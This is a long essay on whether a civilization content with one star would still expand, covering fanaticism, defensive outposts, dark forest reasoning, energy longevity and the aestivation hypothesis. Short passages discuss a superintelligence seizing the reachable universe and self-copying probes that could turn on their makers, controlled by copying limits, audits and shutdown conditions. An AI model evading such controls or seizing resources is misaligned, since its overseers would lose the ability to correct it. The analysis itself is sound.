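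Timid theories also imply that the value of helping people can depend on distant events. If value is bounded and a great deal of good happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe may already be near the limit, so improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, because what happened in those galaxies doesn't seem to make suffering on Earth any less important.

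Their argument relies on separability, the principle that lets a planner ignore places she can't affect. Russell shows that this principle leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters and there is no limit to how many lives a lottery can create. In lottery W, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. W creates 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but always create one life fewer, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

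Russell then links X and Y with an extra coin, so that whenever one of them creates a single life, the other creates one fewer than twice as many as W does. Together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, so separability implies that an outcome is better than itself.

Russell concludes that the argument from distant galaxies fails in its general form, though he says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. More restricted versions of the principle still support fanaticism. His lottery also requires prizes of unlimited size, which a finite reachable universe can't provide, so a civilization choosing among real galaxies could still treat them separately.

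Another response is to treat formal theories as optional. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post inspired by Beckstead and Thomas's paper, argues that people can set decision theory aside without being irrational when huge values lead it into paradox. Humans did without it for most of their history. That might let the people of the utopia decline the gamble with a clear conscience, but it gives them less guidance about stars they could have at no risk.

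### From satisfaction to restraint

None of these gambles tells the comfortable civilization to leave a star alone if it can have it safely. For that, the argument needs further steps:

1. The civilization can meet nearly all its wants with the resources of one star, or a few.
2. Once it has done so, another star adds almost nothing that it values.
3. Claiming another star has some cost or carries some risk.
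4. The civilization therefore has no reason to expand, and it doesn't.

Much of the support for these steps comes from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations if it's easy to spread through a galaxy. Researchers often classify civilizations on the Kardashev scale by whether they use the energy available to a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) suggests that human population and energy use could level off well below Type I, and that other civilizations may therefore not have to expand to support themselves. They might still expand for other reasons.

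*Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) makes the most detailed case that advanced civilizations stay compact. It contrasts an "Empire-State", which spreads through the galaxy and keeps increasing its population, with a "City-State", which concentrates on making better use of what it has. The City-State stays in its own planetary system, perhaps bringing in some resources from nearby ones. It would not have to leave even when its star died, because the gravitational field of the burnt-out remnant holds at least ten times as much usable energy as fusion provides.

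Ćirković also argues that the urge to expand is a legacy of natural selection. Animals fill every available niche and leave as many offspring as they can because those that did so in the past outbred the rest. He expects such drives to fade if a civilization's members become computer minds or robots, and he criticizes futurists who predict that minds will change completely while keeping the same Darwinian goals. But some reasons for settling the stars are not Darwinian. A total utilitarian wants more happy lives because she thinks they are good, and her argument would be just as convincing to a computer mind. Copying minds could also bring back selection in a new form.

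The historical evidence is weaker. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* points out that history has produced countless city-states, from ancient Greece to Mayan Mexico, but no more than two dozen empires. But Rome eventually ruled most of the Greek city-states, so the number of states is little evidence of who ends up with the territory.

Ćirković thinks that a civilization becomes less efficient beyond a certain size, because signals take longer to cross it and pick up more noise. Since even the nearest star is more than four light years away, this would deter a civilization that wants to think and act as one, but not one that is happy to found independent colonies.

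According to the summary in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum's sustainability solution holds that large-scale expansion is too demanding to sustain, so most civilizations would be compact or would grow so slowly that it hardly matters. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that fast expansion may not be worthwhile but argues that automated industry could expand slowly and quietly without settlers, and that this might be the rational way for a sustainable civilization to grow. If so, a civilization could still expand by machine even if settlement were too demanding.

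*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) comes closest to the full argument. It proposes that old societies and very advanced AIs would be cooperative and would want a good reason to do anything as disruptive as converting a galaxy to their own use. They would have no such reason if the benefits of additional resources keep diminishing. The paper adds that rapid reproduction is less useful than it sounds, because on a surface the number of descendants that can find room grows only with the square of the elapsed time.

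In this version, diminishing returns lead to restraint only if the civilization also regards the disruption as bad. Otherwise, it would have reason to go ahead whenever the benefit, however small, outweighed what it had to give up.

### Why a small gain may be enough

The weakest of the four steps is the claim that another star adds almost nothing. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, launching probes to it would also take almost no resources, so the gain could still outweigh the resources used. The argument avoids that comparison only if the civilization can satisfy its wants completely, so that the gain is exactly zero.

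To leave most stars alone, a satisfied civilization would have to be certain that only its wants mattered. Suppose it is 99.9999% confident that one star is enough for everything of value, and gives the remaining one-in-a-million chance to the view that value grows in proportion to the number of stars settled. If the two views agree on the value of the home star, settling 10²² stars has an expected value of about 10¹⁶ home stars. If they agree on the value of the best possible future, and extinction counts as zero on both, settling is worth only about a millionth of that future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find no settled way to choose between such scales, but the expected gain is above zero on either one.

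Beckstead and Thomas argue that this problem is general. An agent that handles uncertainty about values by calculating expected utility becomes reckless if it gives any credence to a reckless theory. They mention approaches that avoid this result, and the comfortable civilization would need one of them to remain satisfied with its star.

Restraint would be much more secure if a civilization had a positive reason to stay home. Critics of Bostrom's work on superintelligence have suggested a possible source for such a reason. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over everyone else would probably claim most of the reachable universe, since resources are useful for almost any goal. He also holds that almost any goal can go with high intelligence (the orthogonality thesis).

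The critics point out that these goals include preserving unspoiled nature, using resources sparingly and keeping all activity inside the solar system. They think developers might plausibly give an AI such goals, but they can't say how likely that is compared with goals that favour expansion. An AI that cared about leaving other planetary systems untouched would have a reason not to use them even if doing so took no effort or resources. It might still send probes to make sure nobody else used them.

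## The view that a satisfied civilization would expand for safety

A civilization that wants nothing from the stars may still fear what others could do with them. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people without a government fight for three reasons. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about interstellar war, lists them as competition for scarce resources, "diffidence" (violence out of concern for one's own safety) and glory. Satiable wants remove most of the competition but not the fear, because a civilization that has everything it wants still has a lot to lose.

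The argument for staying at home depends on the assumption that another star would add almost nothing of value. That assumption is false if holding the star makes the home star safer, even if the civilization's other wants are easily met.

### Four reasons to claim unwanted stars

The precaution that takes the fewest resources is a ring of warning posts, small instruments around other stars that detect attackers and send a signal home. The civilization would have to place something at each star but would use almost none of the star's resources, since a telescope and a transmitter can run on a tiny fraction of its light. How far out the posts must be depends on how fast an attacker travels.

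A buffer of occupied systems could also stop an attack. Attackers who had to refuel or build weapons on the way would have to fight for each stopping place, and interceptors could set out from systems far out from the home star. The defenders would need factories and stockpiles, so they would have to use some of the material in each system, though perhaps only a few asteroids. The buffer would need to be about as deep as the distance attackers can travel without stopping. Against probes like Armstrong and Sandberg's, which fly between galaxies without stopping, it would serve only as a base for interceptors.

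A civilization might also claim stars to keep a future rival from using their resources. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that an unclaimed system goes to whoever lands first, because property rights are hard to enforce against colonists who travel at a substantial fraction of light speed. On that assumption, a civilization can't reserve a galaxy just by announcing a claim. Armed probes stationed there would be enough if they could keep newcomers out. Otherwise, the civilization would have to use up the resources or destroy them. Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, notes that desperate defenders could easily destroy everything of value in a system except the star.

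The most drastic aim is to prevent a rival from arising at all. The civilization would place a watcher near every planet where intelligent life might evolve, with orders to intervene before that life becomes dangerous. The watchers need very little matter and energy, but they have to be everywhere and arrive early. This plan also commits a civilization that is gentle at home to interfering with creatures who have done nothing wrong, and possibly to killing them. The same watchers could deal with a breakaway faction from home, as Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes were meant to do.

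Even a civilization that expands to prevent attacks has reason to stop somewhere, unlike one with linear values. A probe can protect the home star only by meeting attackers, or people who would otherwise have become attackers. On Ord's figures, nothing a probe met beyond the nearest 2 billion galaxies could still reach the home star, so a civilization that cares only about that star has no reason to send probes further. If it comes to value its outposts for their own sake, the limit moves outward, because each outpost also needs protection.

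### How much warning an outpost gives

Suppose an outpost at distance d from home sees an attacker pass at speed v and reports at once. The report travels at the speed of light, c, and arrives after d/c. The attacker arrives after d/v, so home has a warning time of d(1/v − 1/c).

| Attacker's speed | Notice from an outpost 100 light years away | Distance needed for a century's notice |
|---|---|---|
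| 10% of light speed | 900 years | 11 light years |
| 50% | 100 years | 100 light years |
| 90% | 11 years | 900 light years |
| 99% | 1 year | 9,900 light years |

Warning posts around a few neighbouring stars give enough notice of slow attackers. To get a century's notice of attackers travelling at 99% of light speed, a civilization would need a ring of posts enclosing about 4% of the area of the Milky Way's disc, or some ten billion stars if they were evenly spread. No outpost can give notice of an attack by a beam of light.

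Outposts also add less than the table suggests, because the flash of a launch or a braking rocket reaches telescopes at home as early as an outpost's report would. Outposts are useful when the attacker is too small and dark to see from home, as a coasting probe of a few kilograms might be.

Setting up the nearby posts would take very little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* counts roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years and assumes a probe mass of ten kilograms. Sending one probe to each system at 10% of light speed would require about 4.5×10¹⁹ joules of kinetic energy in total. The comfortable civilization, which runs on about 10¹⁶ watts, uses that much energy in 75 minutes, though launcher losses and fuel for braking would raise the total. The last probe would arrive after a thousand years.

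### The preemption calculation

Let p be the chance that a rival eventually destroys the civilization if it stays at home, and q the chance if it expands. Let L be the value it would lose if destroyed, and C the value it would give up to expand. Expansion is worthwhile if (p − q) × L is greater than C. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* uses a similar inequality for a different danger, a local catastrophe that would wipe out a civilization with no backup elsewhere.

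Suppose a civilization already collects the Sun's whole output and expects to do so for a billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion fleet would take six hours of that output, or about 7×10⁻¹³ of the billion-year supply. If the civilization would lose everything by being destroyed, the launch is worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of destruction by only one in a trillion.

Fear of rivals also gives the civilization a reason to hurry. Suppose the chance that a rival somewhere gets an unbeatable head start is one in a billion each year. Waiting 10,000 years would then lose, in expectation, about a hundred-thousandth of everything the civilization values, and waiting six hours would lose as much as the launch uses up. A total utilitarian with no rivals to fear loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies for each year of delay. Relative to what each values, the satisfied civilization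 has five times as much reason to hurry. While both were expanding, an observer would have trouble telling their fleets apart.

The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real one. Philosophical Disquisitions objects to this reasoning. If every minimally plausible danger deserved precautions whenever the stakes were high, many ordinary activities would call for extreme caution. People who reason this way are also the most likely to strike first at a speculative threat. The post calls for clearer standards of how plausible a danger must be before it deserves precautions.

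Bounded value keeps L finite, so the calculation doesn't lead to fanaticism in Russell's sense. But because C is so close to zero, the result depends almost entirely on whether q is smaller than p. If expansion raises the danger by one part in a trillion, the same calculation favors staying home just as strongly. A civilization that can't tell which chance is larger can't use the formula to decide.

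The other side can make the same calculation. Two civilizations that each want a single star would both prefer that neither expanded. Each might expand anyway, because it can't be sure the other is satisfied and a promise of restraint is easy to fake. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, doubts that friendly signals would reassure anyone, because aggressors may not care whether a weaker species is peaceful, and aliens who looked closely at Earth would find human intentions "at best, mixed and fickle".

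Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* takes this suspicion to an extreme, with a universe in which civilizations hide and destroy any others they find. It reasons from two axioms: survival is a civilization's primary need, and civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. A satisfied civilization is an exception to the second axiom. *Dark Forest Theory*, a blog post that rebuilds the reasoning as a formal game, finds that the two axioms aren't sufficient. Whether silence and preemption are equilibria, meaning strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone, depends on further conditions. Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* argues that fear of a murderous aggressor isn't a good reason to become one.

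### Colonies as future rivals

A civilization that expands for safety may create the rivals it feared. The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes this case about humanity in *Dark Skies*. He expects a multi-planet species to form an anarchy of states that is highly prone to total war, with Earth at a disadvantage. Settlers would need to redirect asteroids, and anyone who can do that could aim one at a planet. He also expects settlers to diverge into several species, which would make wars between worlds more likely. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he thinks that colonies could build dangerous AI beyond Earth's control, and that humanity should stay on Earth for at least a few centuries.

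*Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) similarly concludes that humanity could be more likely to be annihilated in a colonized universe. Philosophical Disquisitions summarizes a longer article in which Torres argues, drawing on Hobbes, that peace requires an authority strong enough to enforce it, and that no such authority could work between the stars. Colonists would evolve into species that didn't understand one another, messages would take too long for shared institutions to function, and very long-range weapons would make deterrence unreliable. On Earth, democracy and trade may help keep peace between states that have no common government, but nothing guarantees that colonies would be democratic or trade with each other.

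Philosophical Disquisitions replies that this shows only that colonists couldn't rule out a catastrophic war. It argues that isolation makes one less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. Ćirković, replying to Torres, points out that people would also diversify if they stayed on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. He also rejects the more extreme weapons. Unbinding the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6×10⁵⁰ joules, the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. That is a fair reply about galaxies, but breaking up an Earth-sized planet takes only about 2.5×10³² joules, roughly a week of the Sun's output.

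A civilization that expands only for safety doesn't need settlers, who are the subject of most of this dispute. It could use warning posts without people, which have no politics and no descendants. Machines that can copy themselves and fight are riskier. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* proposes to control them with a limit on copying, local audits and shutdown conditions. The audits have to be local because a message to a probe 100 light years away and its reply would take 200 years. At the top of the paper's range, the network would have a billion nodes. If each had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of turning on its makers, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. The other nodes around it might contain it, unless it could outgrow them.

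The colony objection therefore counts heavily against a settled buffer but hardly at all against a ring of telescopes. Another argument concerns timing. *The Case Against The Stars*, a post about a book critical of space colonization, presents the argument that nobody should now start irreversible processes such as founding self-sufficient, autonomous colonies. A civilization that waits can launch later, but it can't recall a colony that no longer obeys. If rivals exist, however, waiting may also be irreversible.

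A civilization that stays at home is still in danger from its own people. A faction that controlled a thousandth of the Sun's output could launch the whole fusion fleet in 250 days. If the civilization stays because it fears its own descendants, it has to prevent anyone from ever leaving. According to the summary of *Dark Skies*, Deudney doesn't deal adequately with the coercion this would take.

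### Being seen, and hiding

Large-scale expansion is also conspicuous. Taking apart Mercury and surrounding the Sun with collectors would change the Sun's light in a way that any astronomer with a good enough telescope could notice. Hanson's model of colonization gives colonists no obvious reason to hide, but Kent thinks they might have one.

Kent supposes that species compete across interstellar distances and that inhabited planets are hard to find. The surviving species would then mostly be the ones nobody noticed. Some would hide on purpose, and others would lack the technology or interest to announce themselves. Even a species that prefers to be left alone might attack a conspicuous neighbour, because that neighbour could draw predators to the area and would probably become more conspicuous over time. A satisfied civilization that launched probes in every direction would be extremely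 conspicuous, so it might provoke such an attack.

Attacking is conspicuous too, as Kent acknowledges. If species A destroys species B, species C may notice that B has gone quiet and infer that A is nearby. If that prospect deters A, B can go on broadcasting in safety. Kent replies that species would differ in caution, so selection would suppress conspicuous behaviour without eliminating it. He admits that this isn't obviously the most likely outcome. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) adds another reason not to attack. Any civilization weak enough to fear another must also fear retaliation for striking first. If civilizations are so close together that victims have no time to prepare, civilizations are probably also common, and many of them would witness the attack.

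Kent nevertheless thinks that a rational species should probably stay quiet. If life is common, others are likely to be more advanced, so a typical species should expect to lose a struggle. Even a small chance of extinction may outweigh the new habitats and knowledge that expansion would bring. This reasoning applies more strongly to the comfortable civilization, which has almost no use for new habitats. Kent ends by suggesting that a species may be able to safely colonize only a limited territory, and that people should consider how to live almost indefinitely on the solar system's resources alone.

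Some would go beyond silence and hide. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World* relies on an "Undetectability Conjecture", according to which all sufficiently advanced civilizations camouflage their planets, so that outside observers receive only distorted data. Concealing life would be difficult. A speaker on Big Think notes that Earth's industry could be visible only within about 200 light years, because its light has traveled no further, but that much more distant observers could detect life from Earth's oxygen-rich atmosphere. The comfortable civilization could probably conceal how advanced it was, since the power it uses is only about 6% of the power of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

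Hiding protects a civilization only from enemies that search for targets before they set out. Colonizers with linear values would send a probe to every star, whether or not they had detected anything there, and would find the hidden civilization on arrival. Ćirković similarly argues that if humanity stayed on Earth, other species would take the resources it left, and any aggressive faction among them would find it an easy target. He doesn't say how a humanity that had spread out would fare against a species with a million years' head start.

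### Whether distance protects the defender

A civilization that could easily defend one star would not need a buffer. Ćirković thinks the defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and concentrating forces. Raiders would have little reason to come, since billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. In his view, only a huge technological gap could overcome this advantage. Such a gap is possible between humans and aliens, but very unlikely between two branches of humanity.

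Distance also makes an attacker's information old. Suppose attackers 100 light years away set out at half the speed of light. They see their target as it was a century ago and will arrive in 200 years, so the target will have had 300 years to change. If they travel at almost the speed of light, it will still have had about 200. *MAD with Aliens?* treats this lag as an extremely serious problem for the attacker. High speed can reduce the defender's warning to almost nothing, but the attacker still has to plan without knowing what the target will be like when it arrives.

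The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply to Deudney, makes a similar argument about the solar system. A hostile force moving in from the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, could take years to arrive and would be visible long before it was a direct threat. The article also predicts that abundant energy and materials will make wars over resources obsolete. Kent is less confident that abundance brings peace. He imagines Earth falling to three bored students from Sirius with borrowed laboratory equipment, and notes that great empires have taken small and unpromising territories because it took so little effort.

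A large enough rival could still overwhelm a strong defence. Suppose that military strength is proportional to the stars a civilization uses, and that defending multiplies it by a thousand. A civilization using one star could then hold out against a rival using a thousand. But a rival using all 10¹¹ stars of a large galaxy could send a million stars' worth of force by committing a hundred-thousandth of its strength. To withstand everything that rival had, a civilization that wanted only one star would need to use 10⁸. It would have to turn their matter and energy into weapons, because police probes beside untouched stars would add nothing to its strength.

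A buffer of extra stars might not protect a civilization from a rival with far better technology. If the rival is small and no more advanced, the home star is probably safe without a buffer. The buffer matters only when the two sides are close enough in strength for extra resources to change the outcome. This is a reason to deny resources to rivals early, before they grow.

### Facts that would decide between expanding and hiding

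To judge whether expansion is needed for safety, it would help most to know how fast an attacker could send something destructive and whether anyone could see it coming. A ten-kilogram probe at 10% of light speed hits with about the energy of a one-megaton bomb, which could ruin a city but not a civilization spread over a planetary system. If destroying such a civilization takes fleets heavy enough to detect from a distance, a few thousand warning posts would provide most of the safety that expansion could offer. If small, fast projectiles are enough, the posts are nearly useless, and a frightened civilization has to choose between hiding and getting everywhere first.

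Whether a satisfied civilization would be safer hiding or expanding depends on what other civilizations are like. Hiding protects better against hunters who attack whatever they notice, while early expansion protects better against colonizers who go everywhere. We can't infer from the silence of the sky which danger is real. The sky would be silent if species were hiding, as Kent suggests, or if aliens had either destroyed themselves by expanding or recognized the danger and stayed home, as Deudney suggests. It would also be silent if the universe were empty.

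Retaliation deters only attackers whom victims or witnesses can identify. A projectile that coasted for centuries after a brief launch might be untraceable, and a civilization that had seen one would have more reason to hide than to hold territory.

The case for expanding for safety also depends on whether armed, self-copying guards can keep the same goals for millions of years without supervision. If they can, a satisfied civilization could hold the nearest 2 billion galaxies, leave nearly every star untouched and add little to its own danger. If their goals drift, each new guard adds to the risk, and the safest fleet may be a few thousand unarmed telescopes that cannot copy themselves.

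## The view that a civilization seeking to last would gather stars and save them

A civilization with no rivals still needs energy for as long as it wants to exist. People who want very little at any one time may need many stars if they want their way of life to last indefinitely.

### How long one star lasts

Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts, counting all the energy in the fuel people burn (Ord's estimate is lower, at 12 trillion watts). That is about 6×10²⁰ joules a year, which by E = mc² is the energy in seven tons of matter. The Sun emits that much in less than two millionths of a second.

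The Sun has a mass of about 2×10³⁰ kilograms. Converting all of it into usable energy would yield 1.8×10⁴⁷ joules, enough to power today's world for about 3×10²⁶ years, but nobody knows how to do this. Fusion, which makes the Sun shine, releases much less. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a star like the Sun radiates 0.068% of its mass over its lifetime. That is 1.2×10⁴⁴ joules, enough for about 2×10²³ years at today's rate if a civilization collected and stored it.

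The last column of the table shows how many Sun-like stars a civilization would have to convert entirely into energy to last 10³⁴ years. Some physical theories predict that protons eventually decay, which would destroy ordinary matter. Sandberg and colleagues assume that this takes at least 10³⁴ years.

| Power use | One Sun, whole mass | One Sun, fusion only | Suns needed for 10³⁴ years, whole mass |
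|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world, 2×10¹³ watts | 2.8×10²⁶ years | 1.9×10²³ years | 35 million |
| The comfortable civilization, 10¹⁶ watts | 5.7×10²³ years | 3.8×10²⁰ years | 18 billion |
| The Sun's entire output, 4×10²⁶ watts | 1.4×10¹³ years | 10¹⁰ years | 7×10²⁰ |

The average star is smaller than the Sun, so the comfortable civilization would need about a tenth of the stars in the Milky Way. If it could use only fusion, it would need about 1,500 times as many, or the stars of well over a hundred galaxies. The extra stars would let the civilization last longer but would not make its members richer.

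If a civilization uses power P and each star provides energy E, then R stars keep it going for R × E / P years. If it values every additional year equally, the value of its stars is proportional to R, as it is for a total utilitarian. So a civilization can be completely satisfied with how it lives and still have linear values, because it always wants more time. But if the comfortable civilization would be content with a trillion years, it needs only about three billionths of the energy that the Sun releases by fusion.

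### Backups around other stars

A civilization that wants to last also has to avoid losing everything at once. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, calls even a whole planetary system "a single point of failure". A war, an engineered pandemic, an AI failure or an eruption of its star could kill everyone in it. He expects a prudent civilization to send slow machines carrying scientific records, cultural archives, genomes and embryos to nearby stars.

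Ivliev's condition for sending backups resembles the preemption calculation: pV > c, where p is now the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end a civilization with no backup, V is the value the civilization puts on its survival and heritage, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups use. At 1% of light speed, one of his ten-kilogram probes has 4.5×10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, and launching one a year for 10,000 years would supply every system within 100 light years. The comfortable civilization uses as much energy as one probe carries every 0.005 seconds, so at one launch a year c is about 10⁻¹⁰.

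The condition assumes that a backup always works. A more realistic version would multiply p by the chance that a backup survives and can revive the civilization. But even if that chance is only one in a thousand, and the chance of a disaster is one in a million per billion years, the probes are still worth several times what they use up, provided that losing the civilization is as bad as losing its whole energy budget.

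Probes carrying an archive of genomes and books could restart a culture, but they would not save anyone who died at home. Such an archive may satisfy people who want their civilization to last, but those who want to go on living themselves would have to travel or send copies of their minds.

A civilization could survive disasters with few sites. Suppose each site has an even chance of being destroyed in any billion years, and the survivors rebuild whatever was lost. The chance that a hundred sites all fail in the same billion years is one in 2¹⁰⁰. Over 10³⁴ years, which contain 10²⁵ such periods, the total risk is less than one in 100,000. Sandberg and colleagues cite the more general result that a system has some chance of lasting forever if it keeps adding backups at a logarithmic rate, although decaying matter would eventually prevent this in practice.

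This calculation assumes the disasters are independent, but wars and AI failures could spread between sites along the routes used for repairs. Still, the wish for redundancy is satiable. A few hundred scattered sites would meet it, and the network of up to a billion machines that Ivliev imagines is much larger than survival requires.

Ivliev also considers the idea that advanced civilizations turn inward and put everything into dense, efficient computing. He replies that this would justify having no backups only if the last unit of energy were always worth more in a computer than in a probe.

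### Endless life on a few hours of sunlight

Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, worked out how endless life could run on a finite store of energy. He reasoned that if consciousness depends on a creature's structure rather than its material, engineers could rebuild the creature to run at any temperature. A copy at half the temperature would have the same experiences but think half as fast. It would use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

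Cooling isn't enough by itself, because below a certain temperature a creature could no longer get rid of its waste heat. The power it needs falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube.

Hibernation avoids this problem, because the creature would radiate heat all the time but be awake for a shrinking share of it. Suppose its temperature falls in proportion to t⁻ᵖ, where t is the age of the universe, and the share of time it spends awake falls at the same rate. Its experience then accumulates as the integral of t⁻²ᵖ, which grows without limit if p is at most 1/2. Its energy use accumulates as the integral of t⁻³ᵖ, which has a finite total if p is more than 1/3. Any p between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore gives endless experience on finite energy. Dyson chose 3/8 and calculated that a society as complex as humanity would need about 6×10³⁰ joules to last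 forever, about as much as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

Experience in such a life would grow only as the fourth root of time, so having ten times as many experiences would take 10,000 times as long.

Accelerating expansion leaves a faint background heat of about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), which rules this plan out. Once the society is that cold, every waking moment uses a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store can power only a finite number of them. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman raise further problems that would apply even without acceleration. The hibernators need an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A finite object also has a gap between its lowest energy state and the next one up. When the temperature is far below that gap, the object freezes and can't process information.

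Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepted the argument about frozen states for digital life, which stores information in discrete states. He denied that it applied to analog life, such as the intelligent cloud of dust in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. As the cloud cooled it would expand, and the number of states available to each grain would grow with the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. But Dyson's reply doesn't help in an accelerating universe, because the cloud can't get colder than its surroundings.

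The physics therefore determines whether the wish to live forever is satiable. On Dyson's original assumptions, the energy the Sun radiates in a few hours would be enough, so no civilization would need a second star for that purpose. In an accelerating universe, no amount of energy is enough, but each additional star would let a civilization last longer. Krauss and Starkman estimate that creatures with a metabolism like ours could in principle exist for more than 10⁵⁰ years. Supplying one person with 200 watts for that long would require converting the entire mass of about 3.5 trillion Suns into energy.

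### What a saver loses by waiting

Stars use up their fuel whether or not anybody needs the energy. Each second the Sun gives off enough energy to power today's world for more than 600,000 years, and almost all of it escapes into empty space. A civilization that can use only starlight therefore has good reason to build collectors early around every star it wants.

If a civilization can turn matter into energy, it loses so little through starlight that Sandberg and colleagues see no reason for it to put out its stars or surround them with collectors while it waits.

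Other losses are harder to prevent. About 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in black holes, where it can provide energy but no longer serve as building material. Colliding galaxies throw gas and stars into intergalactic space. To avoid a collision, a civilization would have to change a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometers per second, which would use up at least 3.5% of the galaxy's total mass. Because most of a galaxy's mass is dark matter, the maneuver would consume nearly all of its ordinary matter if only ordinary matter could power it. In that case, a civilization that was saving ordinary matter should let the galaxies collide.

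Galaxies also fall apart by themselves. Over about 10¹⁹ years, close encounters between stars will throw many of them out of the Milky Way, and its central black hole will swallow the rest. A civilization that wanted to use those stars for 10³⁴ years would have to collect them before then.

Cosmic expansion sets an earlier deadline, roughly 150 billion years on Ord's figures, for gathering matter from outside the Local Group. The comfortable civilization loses nothing by missing it if it can use the whole mass of its stars, because the Milky Way holds all it needs for 10³⁴ years. A civilization that used as much power as the Sun puts out would need about four billion galaxies to last that long, so it would have to start early.

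A civilization could leave distant matter where it is and start separate colonies there, but those would not help the home civilization last longer. Bringing the matter home would use up much of it as fuel. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that about 7.7% of all the reachable mass could arrive, which is still some 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster. If dark matter and thin gas can't power the journey, the amount falls about a hundredfold.

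### Sleeping until the universe is colder

Computers sometimes have to erase information, for example when they correct errors or reuse memory. Erasing a bit, a single 0 or 1, replaces two possible states with one. This lowers the computer's entropy, a measure of disorder. Total entropy can't fall, so entropy elsewhere must rise by at least as much, usually because the computer gives off heat.

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Space is now at about 3 kelvin, so one joule can erase about 3.5×10²² bits. The universe will reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, when one joule could erase about 4×10⁵² bits, or about 10³⁰ times as many.

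Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would expand early, secure its raw materials and then sleep until the universe was cold, when the same energy could power more computation. By then, the mass of the Earth could power more computation than burning the entire observable universe could today. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot season.

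The practical gain would be smaller, because a civilization heats itself by using energy. Suppose it filled a supercluster and had to use up all the ordinary matter there within 10³³ years. By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, its temperature would be about eight millionths of a kelvin, so it would get roughly 400,000 times as much computation from each joule as it could today. Using energy 10,000 times more slowly would keep it cooler, but would give only ten times as much computation in total.

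Expanding also greatly increases how much a civilization can compute. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization launching probes at 99% of light speed could reach about 70,000 times the mass of a supercluster. The gains from territory and from cold multiply each other, so a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should pursue both. It has to expand before it goes dormant, because distant galaxies will move out of reach while it waits and latecomers could claim the nearer ones.

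The sleep is also risky. With linear values, a 10³⁰-fold gain after 1.4 trillion years is worth waiting for only if the chance of losing everything stays below about one in 20 billion per year. If rivals posed even a one-in-a-billion risk each year, the civilization would almost certainly not survive the wait. Sandberg and colleagues expect mature civilizations to have reduced such risks to a minimum. They add that a civilization that can pause itself would experience the wait as an instant.

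### The thermodynamic objection

Hanson's *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* illustrates the hypothesis with a charged battery, which would supposedly run about 10³⁰ times as many computing steps if its owner saved it until the universe was cold. Hanson thinks the physics behind this claim is wrong. He set out the objection in full with Riedel and Charles Bennett, one of the founders of the physics of computation, in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019).

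"Comment on 'The Aestivation Hypothesis for Resolving Fermi's Paradox'" disputes the premise that entropy from erased bits has to go into the cosmic background. The universe is full of objects that are not yet in equilibrium, and these can absorb entropy too. Waiting would make sense if the background were the only place to put entropy, because each erasure would take less energy under a colder sky. On the paper's view, the scarce resource is negentropy, the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky.

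For example, an ideal engine could run between two blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, that each absorb 1,000 joules for every degree they warm. The engine could power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the colder block. By the time both blocks reached 250 kelvin, the machine could have erased about 4.7×10²⁵ bits. This number does not depend on the temperature of the cosmic background, so waiting for the background to cool would not increase it.

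Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting makes sense once a civilization has brought all its matter to the same temperature. From then on, only the temperature difference between its matter and the sky can power further erasures. If its matter is at 3 kelvin and the sky eventually cools to 0.3 kelvin, a civilization that waits and uses the whole difference at once can erase about 250 times as many bits as one that uses it in a hundred small steps as the sky cools.

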